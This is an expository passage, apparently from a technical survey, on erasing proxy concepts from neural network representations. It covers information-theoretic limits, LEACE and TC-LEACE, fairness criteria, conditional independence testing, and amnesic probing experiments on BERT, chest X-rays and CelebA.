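Here I is mutual information, and H(Y | Z) is the entropy of the label given the proxy, or how uncertain the label remains once the proxy is known. The first step holds because adding a variable cannot reduce information. The next step uses the chain rule, where I(R′; Z) is zero because R′ and Z are independent.

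In the collection of 100 photographs, 90% of the animals stand on their usual ground. Identifying the animal takes 1 bit of information, and H(Y | Z) is 0.47 bits. A fully erased representation can therefore keep at most 0.47 bits about the animal, however good the eraser is. A representation that identifies every animal must carry at least 0.53 bits about the ground.

The true maximum in this example is even lower. For any possible value r of R′, independence requires P(r | grass) = P(r | snow). Writing each side as a weighted average over cows and penguins and rearranging gives

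P(r | cow) − P(r | penguin) = 0.2 × [P(r | cow on snow) − P(r | penguin on grass)].

Cows and penguins can therefore differ at most a fifth as much in R′ as the two kinds of exception do. This limits a classifier using R′ to 60% accuracy and 0.2 bits of information about which animal is shown.

One eraser reaches both limits. It outputs the correct animal for all ten exceptions, five of the 45 cows on grass and five of the 45 penguins on snow. For the other 80 photographs it outputs "unknown". Grass and snow scenes then each produce five outputs of "cow", five of "penguin" and 40 of "unknown". A classifier using these outputs gets the 20 identified photographs right and half of the other 80. This keeps exactly as much information as discarding photographs until each combination of animal and background has five.

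If two evenly split variables disagree in a fraction e of cases, with e at most one half, fully erasing one limits the accuracy of predicting the other to ½ + e. This limit could also explain why Akbari and colleagues found a worse trade-off between erasing race and keeping sentiment when 80% of the happy tweets, but only 20% of the sad ones, were in African-American English. They attribute the worse trade-off to biased estimates of HSIC. But even with perfect estimates, full erasure would limit sentiment accuracy to 70% on an evenly split collection with that skew.

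The same reasoning applies to gender and profession. Suppose a population has equal numbers of women and men, and 9% of the women and 1% of the men are nurses. A classifier using a fully erased representation must predict "nurse" equally often for both groups, so it misclassifies at least 4% of people. MANCE++ erased gender to chance in 3 of the 13 models when profession accuracy could fall by at most 1 point, and in 12 when it could fall by at most 5. This pattern would arise if erasing gender lowered profession accuracy by a few points.

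Actual losses can be much larger than the bound requires, because a representation may mix the proxy with the label more than the data do. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this mixing by how much harder the label is to predict once the proxy is erased. Training a transformation to reduce the mixing before applying existing erasers raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 points at similar levels of leakage.

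### Keeping everything except the proxy

When the downstream task is unknown, an eraser has to preserve as much of the representation R as possible. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that if the erased representation R′ is independent of the concept Z, then I(R′; R) ≤ H(R | Z). Each bit of information about R that R′ keeps beyond this limit leaks at least one bit about Z.

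The paper also describes erasers that reach the bound when R has finitely many values, each value occurs in only one group, and the groups have the same list of probabilities, possibly in a different order. These erasers match values of equal probability across groups and give matched values the same output. When the probabilities differ, a randomised version still achieves independence but keeps less information.

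Reaching this bound does not guarantee a useful result. Suppose R records only the animal and the ground. On grass, 90% of the animals are cows, and on snow, 90% are penguins. The eraser therefore groups cows on grass with penguins on snow as "usual", and penguins on grass with cows on snow as "unusual". This label is independent of the ground and keeps 0.47 bits of information about R, the most possible. But half of the animals in each group are cows, so the label alone gives no information about the animal.

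Simai and colleagues prove a related theorem. An encoder turns R into R′, and a decoder tries to reconstruct R from R′ together with Z. If reconstruction is perfect and R′ is independent of Z, then R′ contains no information about Z, and no other deterministic representation that is independent of Z keeps more information about R. The proof rests on the identity

I(R; R′) = H(R | Z) − H(R | R′, Z),

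which holds whenever R′ is a function of R and independent of Z. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, so I(R; R′) reaches its maximum.

The theorem assumes that R is a one-to-one function of the pair (Z, U), where U is some other content independent of Z. R′ then preserves all the information in U.

But U could be the "usual or unusual" representation instead of the label. This representation satisfies every condition, because someone who knows that a scene is usual and has grass can infer that it contains a cow. Simai and colleagues also change a concept by giving the decoder a different value of Z. In this example, changing grass to snow would turn a cow into a penguin. If U is meant to be the animal, the independence assumption fails, because the animal and the ground are correlated.

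### How close practice comes

Simai and colleagues approximate the theorem's conditions by training the encoder and decoder to minimise squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between R′ and Z. The next table compares results on BERT representations of biographies. The rounded figures come from Simai and colleagues, and the others from Saillenfest and Lemberger. The two papers use different probes, so small gaps between their figures mean little.

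| Method | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Obliviator without profession labels | 56 | 56 |
| Obliviator with profession labels | 56 | 61 |
| Reconstruction and independence | 56 | 74 |

At similar levels of leakage, profession accuracy ranges from 51% to 74%, so most of the accuracy lost with the older methods was avoidable. Simai and colleagues did not test MANCE, and they report the best of five training runs for each method.

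They also ran a simulation in which U and Z were dependent. U had three coordinates, one of which influenced a concept with four values. As they strengthened this influence, a probe's accuracy on the concept stayed at chance and the other two coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the coordinate that influenced the concept became gradually harder to recover. This is encouraging, but real representations may not separate so neatly into coordinates.

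Reconstruction is also imperfect. In one test, Simai and colleagues passed the final-layer states of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen language model through the encoder and decoder with a new value of Z. The model's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely it finds a text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Passing the states through without changing Z raised perplexity by a similar amount. A larger encoding reduced it to 10.9.

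Full independence fails as well. Simai and colleagues tested for it on held-out tweets by comparing HSIC with its value after randomly shuffling Z. They used 20 separate samples of each size and a 5% false-alarm rate, so they would expect about one rejection in 20 even if independence held. The table shows how many samples rejected independence after erasure.

| Task for which the tweets were labelled | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
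|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Sentiment | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Before erasure, the test rejected independence in every sample, regardless of size. The method therefore removed most, but not all, of the dependence, and the test would not have detected the rest with only 1,000 tweets.

When reconstruction is imperfect, another theorem bounds how much of U is lost, provided that small changes in R never correspond to large changes in U. No similar bound applies to leakage when HSIC is small but not zero.

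### Why chance accuracy is a measurement

The leakage figures in this literature are probe accuracies, which depend on the probe and how it was trained. On the tweets labelled for mentions, Simai and colleagues' four-layer network identified race 52.9% of the time, 2.8 points above the 50.1% achieved by guessing. A method that looks up the most similar training examples reached 57.3%, 7.2 points above guessing.

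The probe used to measure MANCE++'s average of zero was fairly small, with 128 hidden units and at most 200 training steps. The probes that guided MANCE's edits had 512 hidden units and 800 training steps. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of probe and are not guarantees.

Probes can miss information even when an edit removes none of it. Simai and colleagues tested MiMiC, which changes a concept by matching the groups' means and covariances, on the toxicity of prompts. New probes identified toxicity from the edited states 71.3% of the time. Applying the inverse of MiMiC's map raised this to 84.9%. A fixed inverse cannot add information, so the first probes had missed some that was still in the edited states.

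In the example of the 100 photographs, we can prove by counting that an eraser achieves independence, because there are only four kinds of photograph and we know how many there are of each. We can't do this for a vector of hundreds of real numbers because nobody knows its full distribution, and a probe that performs at chance doesn't prove independence.

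## Erasing a concept overall and within each class of the task

The erasers in the last two sections are designed to hide the proxy across the whole collection, whatever the label. But the label itself can reveal the proxy. In the opening collection of 1,000 photographs, anyone who knows that a picture shows a cow can guess "grass" and be right 95% of the time. No edit to R can prevent this, because the guess doesn't use R.

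He and colleagues call this kind of guess imputation. They distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is the information R adds about Z among cases with the same label. If R ⊥ Z | Y, there is no conditional leakage.

They measure both with AUROC, the probability that a random case with the proxy gets a higher score than a random case without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The best AUROC from the label alone is

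½ + |β|/2, where β = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0).

For the photographs, β is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so predicting the ground from the animal alone gives an AUROC of 0.95. Conditional leakage is measured by comparing only cases that share a label.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Fairness researchers have a name for each target. In their work, Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, and the model's decision takes the place of R. Demographic parity requires the decision to be independent of Z, so a lender would have to approve the same share of applicants from each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds instead, which requires independence only among people with the same label. For a yes-or-no decision, the true positive rate and the false positive rate must each be equal across groups.

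They object to parity partly because it rules out even a perfect predictor when the label and the attribute are correlated. A perfect animal detector outputs "cow" for 95% of the grass photographs and 5% of the snow photographs, which violates parity but satisfies equalized odds, because its output never varies within a class. Parity also allows a lender to approve qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

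LEACE enforces a linear version of parity, since it equalises only the average representations of the two groups. The linear version of equalized odds would equalise these averages within each class.

### Why an eraser cannot meet both targets

Let q be the share of cases with Y = 1. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average representations of the two classes, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ the shares of each class that have the proxy. Write c₁ and c₀ for the covariance of R and Z within each class. The law of total covariance splits the overall covariance into a part within the classes and a part between them:

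Cov(R, Z) = q c₁ + (1 − q) c₀ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

If R is uncorrelated with Z overall and within both classes, every term except the last is zero, so the last must be zero too. Then either ρ₁ = ρ₀, which makes Y and Z independent, or μ₁ = μ₀, which leaves no linear signal about Y in R. So when the label and the proxy are associated, an eraser that keeps a linear signal about the label must leave R correlated with Z overall or within at least one class.

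In the photographs, the terms cancel. LEACE leaves only the quantity s − 0.9g, where s is the shape and g the ground. Its average is 0.19 for cows and −0.19 for penguins, so the part of the covariance between the classes is 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.38 = 0.0855. The covariance within each class is −0.0855. Among cows, the quantity is 0.1 on grass and 1.9 on snow, so anyone who knows the animal can work out the ground from it. SPLINCE has the same problem because it is designed to keep the covariance between R and Y.

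Full independence leads to the same conflict. Suppose R is independent of Z both overall and within each class. For any bounded function f, let h₁ and h₀ be the averages of f(R) in the two classes. Within a class, these averages don't depend on Z, so

E[f(R) | Z = z] = h₀ + P(Y = 1 | Z = z)(h₁ − h₀).

Overall independence requires the same value for z = 0 and z = 1, so β(h₁ − h₀) = 0. If β is not zero, then h₁ = h₀ for every f, so R contains no information about the label. The flash classifier from the opening section meets both conditions, but only because its answer is also independent of the animal.

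This proof requires a label with two values. With three, some information about the label can survive. For example, if horses make up the same share of the grass scenes as of the snow scenes, a representation that records only whether the animal is a horse meets both conditions, although it does not distinguish cows from penguins.

Balancing Y and Z removes the conflict, but meeting one target still doesn't ensure the other. Let Y and Z be independent fair bits and let R = Y xor Z, which is 1 when they differ. R is independent of Z, so no probe using only R can beat chance, yet R and Y together determine Z exactly. Linear erasure has a similar problem. LEACE removes only one direction for a yes-or-no proxy, so if c₁ and c₀ are non-zero and lie along different lines, it leaves some covariance in at least one class.

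### Erasing within each class

He and colleagues propose an eraser with the other target, task-conditional LEACE or TC-LEACE. Fitting it requires records of both Y and Z:

1. Compute c₁ and c₀, the covariances of R and Z within the two classes.
2. Whiten R using the covariance matrix of the whole collection.
3. Remove the directions of the whitened c₁ and c₀, of which there are at most two, and return to the original coordinates.

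The same map then applies to every case, so it can be used on new cases without their labels. This guarantees linear guardedness within each class on the fitting data.

For the photographs, TC-LEACE turns (s, g) into (s, 0.9s). It keeps the shape and replaces the ground with the best linear guess from the shape. Every cow becomes (1, 0.9), whether it stands on grass or snow. The result is still correlated with the ground, as it must be if it identifies the animal. In general, the overall covariance that remains is

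Cov(R′, Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(R′, Y),

which is what conditional independence would imply.

### A test on chest X-rays

The main experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Y is whether the patient has a collapsed lung, and Z is whether the image shows a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. In the imagined scenario, a hospital wants to share representations for diagnosing collapsed lungs without disclosing who has had treatment.

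| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No collapsed lung | 170 | 15,871 |

Here β is about 0.77, so predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.886. He and colleagues computed representations with RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. They fitted the erasers on one set of patients, used a second set to train two attackers (logistic regression and a small neural network) to detect the tube, and tested the attackers on a third. The table gives the AUROC of whichever attacker did better on validation data, unless it specifies a linear one.

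| Task | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the tube without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Same, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Diagnosing a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Same, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passed both of the usual audits but left nearly three quarters of the original leakage among patients with the same diagnosis. A linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, as the mathematics guarantees. On new patients, an attacker without the diagnosis reached 0.804, below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone, so the representation seemed to reveal nothing extra. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, an attacker reached 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797).

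The second audit can miss this because about 80% of its comparisons pair patients with different diagnoses. LEACE makes those pairs harder to rank, which can hide good performance on the 20% with the same diagnosis. The same thing happens with the photographs. After LEACE, the best linear score for the ground has an AUROC of about 0.90, below the 0.95 from the animal alone. But a linear score separates grass from snow perfectly among the cows and among the penguins.

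### Where the accuracy goes

LEACE also made the linear diagnosis much worse, and the equal-means condition explains most of the loss. Suppose a linear score is on average d higher for a collapsed lung than for an intact one, with or without a tube. Let m₁ and m₀ be its averages for intact lungs with and without a tube. The average over everyone in group z is then m_z + P(Y = 1 | Z = z) × d. Making the two group averages equal requires

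m₁ − m₀ = −βd.

With β = 0.77, a tube must lower the score by 0.77d. A treated collapsed lung then scores only 0.23d higher than an intact lung without a tube, although this is the most common pairing of lungs that differ in both diagnosis and treatment.

The data fit this account. Before erasure, the linear classifier separated treated collapsed lungs from intact lungs without a tube better than it separated untreated ones (0.949 against 0.886). After LEACE, it separated the treated ones less well than the untreated ones (0.614 against 0.808). Pairs in which only one patient had a tube accounted for 73% of the total loss. He and colleagues used a normal approximation and statistics from before erasure to predict that these pairs would contribute a loss of 0.146, and the actual figure was 0.128. A hospital could therefore estimate the loss before erasing anything.

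TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the loss in the linear classifier, with almost the same conditional leakage as LEACE. If leakage had been measured without conditioning on the diagnosis, TC-LEACE would have ranked as leakier than LEACE. Chest tubes are a known shortcut for diagnosing collapsed lungs, so keeping that shortcut could explain some of the recovered accuracy. It can't explain all of it, because TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on pairs in which neither patient had a tube (0.854 against 0.808).

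The linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE, but only among patients without a collapsed lung. For that class, the eraser had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 images with a tube. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the representations being released, the linear attacker's AUROCs in the two classes were 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. The extra data removed the linear leakage, as the theory predicts. A neural network still reached an AUROC of 0.655 after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE.

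The pattern was similar in two other networks, where TC-LEACE removed about three quarters of the linear loss while conditional leakage rose by about 0.02. That increase is within the experiment's set margin of 0.0785, which is wide. The X-ray evidence also comes from one label and one proxy, and each test set has only 34 images that show a tube but no collapsed lung.

### How removing a difference can add information

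Another method, which earlier researchers proposed for chest X-rays, subtracts the overall difference between the two groups' average representations. He and colleagues found that it increased conditional leakage compared with no erasure. The neural network's AUROC within classes rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with one of the other networks.

In the photographs, erasing the ground overall can reveal it among cows. Suppose R records only the shape s, which is 1 for every cow, so R contains no information about the ground among cows. The average of s is 0.9 on grass and −0.9 on snow because the mix of animals differs. Subtracting each group's average leaves every cow on grass at 0.1 and every cow on snow at 1.9, which identifies the ground perfectly.

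This method can add information because it needs the value of Z for each image it edits. LEACE and TC-LEACE can't add information, because once fitted they compute R′ from R alone.

### A test on 85 pairs of facial attributes

He and colleagues also tested pairs of attributes in CelebA, using one attribute of each pair as the label and the other as the proxy. They chose 100 pairs in advance, and 85 of these had enough images in every combination of the two attributes. The size of β ranged from 0 to 0.684. They computed representations with four general-purpose networks and kept each person's photographs together when splitting the data.

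After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data for every pair and every network. On new people, linear attackers without the label averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the network. The stronger attackers that were given the label averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 among people with the same label. LEACE left at least 91.5% of the original conditional leakage in every network.

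Most of this happens because erasure left nonlinear information in place, which a test that ignored the label would also have detected. Neural networks that were not given the label had average AUROCs between 0.863 and 0.903. The gap between overall and within-class AUROC averaged only 0.003, though it grew with the association. The CelebA results therefore support the warning about linear probes more strongly than the warning about ignoring the label.

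TC-LEACE failed one of the tests planned for CelebA, which was whether it would reduce the part of the linear classifier's loss that comes from comparing people with different values of the proxy. Averaged over all pairs, this part fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but after correction for twelve tests, the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109, above the planned threshold of 0.05. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of this loss. In the third with the weakest, it did slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes up to two directions instead of one. Conditional leakage was slightly lower than with LEACE.

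### Choosing a target

For privacy, the choice depends on what the recipient is allowed to know. If the recipient is entitled to the diagnosis, the within-class target fits better, because hiding what the diagnosis implies about treatment lowers accuracy unnecessarily. If nobody may infer the treatment by any route, overall independence is the right requirement, despite the lost accuracy. TC-LEACE would be unsuitable in that case because it is designed to preserve what the diagnosis implies about treatment.

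For robustness to a changing proxy, the choice depends on how the label and the proxy became associated. The independence conditions that Veitch and colleagues derive for counterfactually invariant models cover three situations:

| How the data arise | Required independence |
|---|---|
| The label influences the input | f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y |
| The input influences the label, and a hidden common cause links label and proxy | f(X) ⊥ Z |
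| The input influences the label, and the way cases entered the dataset links label and proxy | f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y |

The third row also requires the association to be purely spurious, meaning that the proxy and the parts of the input it doesn't affect together contain all of the input's information about the label.

They tested this on Amazon reviews by penalising the MMD between groups, either overall or within classes, and then swapping positive and negative adjectives to see how much the predictions changed. In one task, the model predicted whether the product was clothing, with sentiment as the proxy. The product type influences the text. The within-class penalty made the model less sensitive to the swaps, but the overall penalty made it more sensitive. In another task, the model predicted whether readers found a review helpful. The text influences that label, and a common cause linked the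 label to sentiment, so the overall penalty was appropriate. It improved accuracy when the association between helpfulness and sentiment changed. On MultiNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit a label, the within-class penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and the overall penalty did not.

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) gives a similar mapping with a third outcome. Measurement error leads to demographic parity, selection on the label leads to equalized odds, and selection on the predictors leads to calibration, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same probability of the label in every group. The paper states these as equivalences, so a model that satisfies the statistical condition for its case would also be counterfactually fair.

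Demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong assumptions. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) argues that for any predictor that satisfies parity, there is a causal model that fits the data but in which the predictor is not counterfactually fair. Fawkes and Evans reached a similar conclusion about independence conditions in general.

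### Testing independence within a continuous label

If the label has only a few values, a researcher can test for independence separately in each class, though with the usual problems of small samples and limited probes. If the label is continuous, such as an animal's weight, almost no two cases share a value, so there is no group of cases with the same Y in which to compare R and Z.

Suppose a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which R ⊥ Z | Y. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that the test's chance of detecting any particular conditional dependence is then also at most 5%, for every sample size. A test that ignored the data and raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would do at least as well.

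Ordinary independence is easier to test than independence given Y. Randomly shuffling the values of Z shows what the data would look like if R and Z were independent, so a test can limit false alarms without assuming anything about the distributions of R and Z, and still detect some dependencies. When Y is continuous, shuffling Z among cases with similar values of Y does not work, because those cases may still differ in ways that matter.

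The proof starts with data in which R and Z are dependent given Y. It rounds R to finitely many binary digits and writes those digits far down the binary expansion of Y. This barely changes Y, but its exact value now determines the rounded R, so the rounded R adds nothing about Z once Y is known. With a little noise added to keep the variables continuous, the new data are conditionally independent and look almost identical to the old. Any test that usually detects the dependence in the old data will therefore usually report dependence in the new data too, even though there is none given Y.

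*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler illustration. Let Y be a standard normal variable, and let R and Z each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of Y plus independent noise with variance 1. R and Z have a correlation of about 0.89 and seem unrelated to Y. But the exact value of Y explains all of their dependence, so R ⊥ Z | Y.

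A usable test must therefore assume something about how R and Z vary with Y. Shah and Peters propose predicting R from Y and Z from Y with any suitable regression method, then testing whether the two sets of errors are correlated. When R and Z are single numbers, the false-alarm rate approaches the intended level if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n and some milder conditions hold, so each error can shrink fairly slowly. The thirtieth digit violates this assumption because no practical regression would find it.

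Their test measures only an average covariance, so like any check based on covariance, it can miss dependence. If R and Z are positively correlated among light animals and negatively correlated among heavy ones, the two correlations can cancel in the average. Kernel tests can detect a wider range of dependencies, but they also require estimates of how R and Z vary with Y. He, Pogodin and colleagues show that a kernel test could avoid the impossibility result if these relationships were known exactly. In practice, errors in estimating them cause false alarms, and tuning the kernel for Y to detect more dependence tends to make the false alarms worse.

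More recent work has reduced the problem but not removed it. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) shows that a test run on data as they arrive can limit the excess false alarms over a finite period if its estimates of these relationships are accurate enough. However, the known rates at which the estimates improve with more data can be slow. On several simulated and real benchmarks, the test generally controlled false alarms much better than earlier methods and was competitive at detecting dependence.

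## Information that remains and information the model uses

Leakage figures show what a newly trained probe can recover from R. The model's own later layers may use much less of that information, or use it differently. There are therefore three separate questions to ask about a proxy after decorrelation:

- **Recovery:** can some probe predict Z from R?
- **Reading:** do the model's later layers use the part of R that carries Z?
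- **Reliance:** does the output change when only Z changes?

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found a case where a probe could recover information that the model didn't use. A linear probe on BERT's final representation of a word could tell with 85% accuracy whether the word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But erasing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting the word (94.0% before, 94.2% after) or the probabilities it gave to other words. The result may hold only for that layer, since earlier layers could already have used the phrase boundaries.

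A model can also read the proxy without relying on it. Suppose R has two coordinates, s + g and g, where s is the shape and g is the ground, each +1 or −1 as before. If the last layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first, the ground cancels and the output is s, so moving a cow from grass to snow doesn't change the output. Deleting the second coordinate would make the output s + g, which depends on the ground.

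In the flash example, by contrast, no probe can recover the ground from R, yet changing the ground always flips the answer.

Training can be designed to stop a model relying on information that can still be recovered from R. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had the matching background. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Penalising the output's sensitivity to the direction in R that separates the two backgrounds raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. With three of these penalties, a detector fitted before training could still identify the background almost perfectly. Medical models can also encode information without relying on it, even when trained without such a penalty. Achara, Triantafillou and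 colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, cite clinical tests in which models often encoded age or sex, but this did not always drive unfair predictions.

### Editing the representation

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses the information about Z in R. It erases Z from R, passes the edited vector to the unchanged later layers and measures how the output changes. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase Z and added two controls. One deletes the same number of random directions, to show how much damage any edit of that size would do. The other gives the true values of Z back to the model and retrains the later layers, to see whether the missing information accounts for the damage.

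Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test with three erasers in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any edit.

| Eraser | Grammatical relation erased (%) | Same number of random directions (%) | Fine-grained part of speech erased (%) | Same number of random directions (%) |
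|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 | 4.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 94.0 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 93.7 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than erasing the property, so the test gives no evidence about what information BERT uses. INLP used 765 projections to erase part of speech from a representation with 768 dimensions. Mean projection and LEACE each used 45, and deleting 45 random directions had almost no effect, so the drop to 71% with LEACE is good evidence that BERT uses information related to part of speech to predict words.

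The control that returns the true labels is harder to interpret. Returning them raised accuracy to about 97% after LEACE or mean projection, above the original 94.1%. But Elazar and colleagues had found that adding labels and retraining improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without erasure. Recovery in this control therefore shows that the labels can make up for the damage, but it doesn't show that the edit removed only the information in the labels.

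A model may also use information that makes its answers worse. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that erasing information about negation from BERT improved its ranking of sentence pairs at some layers, apparently by removing misleading similarities between them. Checking only whether erasure lowers accuracy would miss this use.

Redundancy can also hide a model's use of information. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) examines how the model AION-1 predicts a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance. The galaxy's spatial extent could be predicted better from one attention head in the first block than from any other, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.77. Switching that head off changed the R² of the redshift predictions by less than 0.002, because the other heads carried much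 of the same information.

Switching off a different head had a much larger effect. It lowered the R² of the redshift predictions by 0.052 overall and by 0.108 for the dustiest galaxies, although a linear probe could recover little about dust from that head's output (R² of 0.26). The head's function is still unknown, so the result does not show that the model uses information about dust itself.

### When a probe removes the wrong feature

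The main confound in amnesic probing is damage to features correlated with the proxy. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a max-margin probe for the proxy can use the label's features even when the proxy's own features identify it perfectly. This happens if the label's features also separate the examples closest to the decision boundary of a probe that uses only the proxy's features.

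Suppose the ground is more conspicuous in the exceptions, so that g is ±1 in typical photographs and ±3 in the others:

| Photograph | R = (s, g) | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Cow on snow | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Penguin on grass | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Penguin on snow | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The sign of g alone identifies the ground. But the gap between the grass and snow photographs is widest along s + g, where the margin is √2, compared with 1 along g. A max-margin probe therefore gives shape and ground equal weight, and one round of INLP removes the s + g direction.

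After the edit, a classifier that originally used only the first coordinate, the shape, gives every typical photograph a score of 0, so it can no longer classify them. Its score for a cow is 0 on grass and 2 on snow, so it now also depends on the ground. Someone using amnesic probing would interpret the lost accuracy as evidence that the classifier had been using the ground before the edit.

Kumar and colleagues saw both effects in experiments. They trained classifiers on data in which the proxy never varied, giving the classifiers no reason to use it, and froze them while running INLP. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the proxy, accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever the label and the proxy were correlated in the data used for erasure.

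In a synthetic task, the label was whether a sentence contained a number word, and the proxy was the sentence's length. The two agreed in 80% of examples. When accuracy began to drop, a common place to stop INLP, changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before erasure.

LEACE can cause similar damage, even though it does not train a probe. In the opening collection, it mixed the ground into the shape coordinate. Fitting LEACE on a jointly balanced collection would avoid this, because shape and ground would then have no covariance.

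### Changing only the proxy in the input

A counterfactual test measures reliance more directly by changing the proxy in the input and comparing the outputs. For example, the test images in Fel and colleagues' version of Waterbirds show each bird on both backgrounds. The main difficulty is that the output may change only because the edited input is unlike anything in training.

Zhang and colleagues checked for this in their study of galaxies. AION-1 predicted redshift with an R² of 0.931 from an image and brightness measurements together, and 0.869 from the measurements alone. They then replaced each image with either a compact blob or a wide blur of the same total brightness. R² fell to 0.556 with the blob and 0.766 with the blur, both lower than with no image.

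They then divided the galaxies into five equal groups by true extent. With the compact blob, R² fell from 0.671 in the least extended group to 0.309 in the most extended. With the wide blur, it rose from 0.540 to 0.793. If the model did worse only because the images were strange, we would expect a similar loss of accuracy in every group. The pattern is good evidence that the model relies on extent, although the substitutes also lack other details of the galaxies' structure.

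Text is harder to edit cleanly because changing one feature usually changes others. On tasks like MultiNLI, models often predict that one sentence follows from another if the two share most of their words, a feature called lexical overlap. To test for this, researchers collect pairs with high overlap in which the second sentence does not follow from the first.

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) compared two such collections. RoBERTa-large, a language model similar to BERT, got 93.6% right on pairs from MultiNLI's own development set but only 56.2% on pairs from HANS, a purpose-built test. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice, so wrong answers could come from trouble with the grammar as well as from reliance on overlap.

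### Features that matter in combination

Joshi and colleagues also question whether a model should ignore such features. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is favourable. The word "not" doesn't determine this by itself, but removing it can reverse the review's meaning, so even an ideal model has to use it. They put lexical overlap in the same category as "not", because changing a word shared by the premise and the conclusion often changes whether the conclusion follows.

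This distinction helps explain what balancing does to R. One experiment compared overlap with an artificial proxy, two exclamation marks added mostly to examples with one label. It measured compression, which is higher when a probe can learn a feature more easily. Balancing the data lowered compression from 47.6 to 10.2 for the exclamation marks but barely changed it for overlap, from 3.5 to 3.6. A probe for overlap was right 90.5% of the time before balancing and 91.5% after.

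Joshi and colleagues argue that a model trained on balanced data still represents overlap because it combines overlap with other features to find the answer. They tested this on sequences of symbols. In one task, the label was the XOR of whether the first two symbols matched and whether the symbol 2 appeared anywhere. The presence of the 2 stayed easy to recover even when it was uncorrelated with the label. When the label depended only on the first two symbols, the presence of the 2 became harder to recover as its correlation with the label weakened.

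Using INLP to remove overlap from the balanced model also lowered task accuracy. In the worst-affected group, accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds, once the probe could no longer detect overlap. Removing the exclamation marks had little effect on the task, so general damage from INLP is a less likely explanation for the drop, though a control with random directions would be stronger evidence.

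A model can use a feature like overlap without failing, as long as it also uses the words that determine what the overlap means. A successful probe or a changed output is therefore not a failure in itself.

### Frozen and retrained layers

Another way to study use is to compare the effects of freezing the later layers with the effects of letting them adapt. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) erases a property from one layer and runs the rest of the network unchanged. This tests what information the existing layers use, but the edited vectors are unlike the ones those layers were trained on. Retraining lets the later layers adjust, but then tests what a model could learn from the edited vectors.

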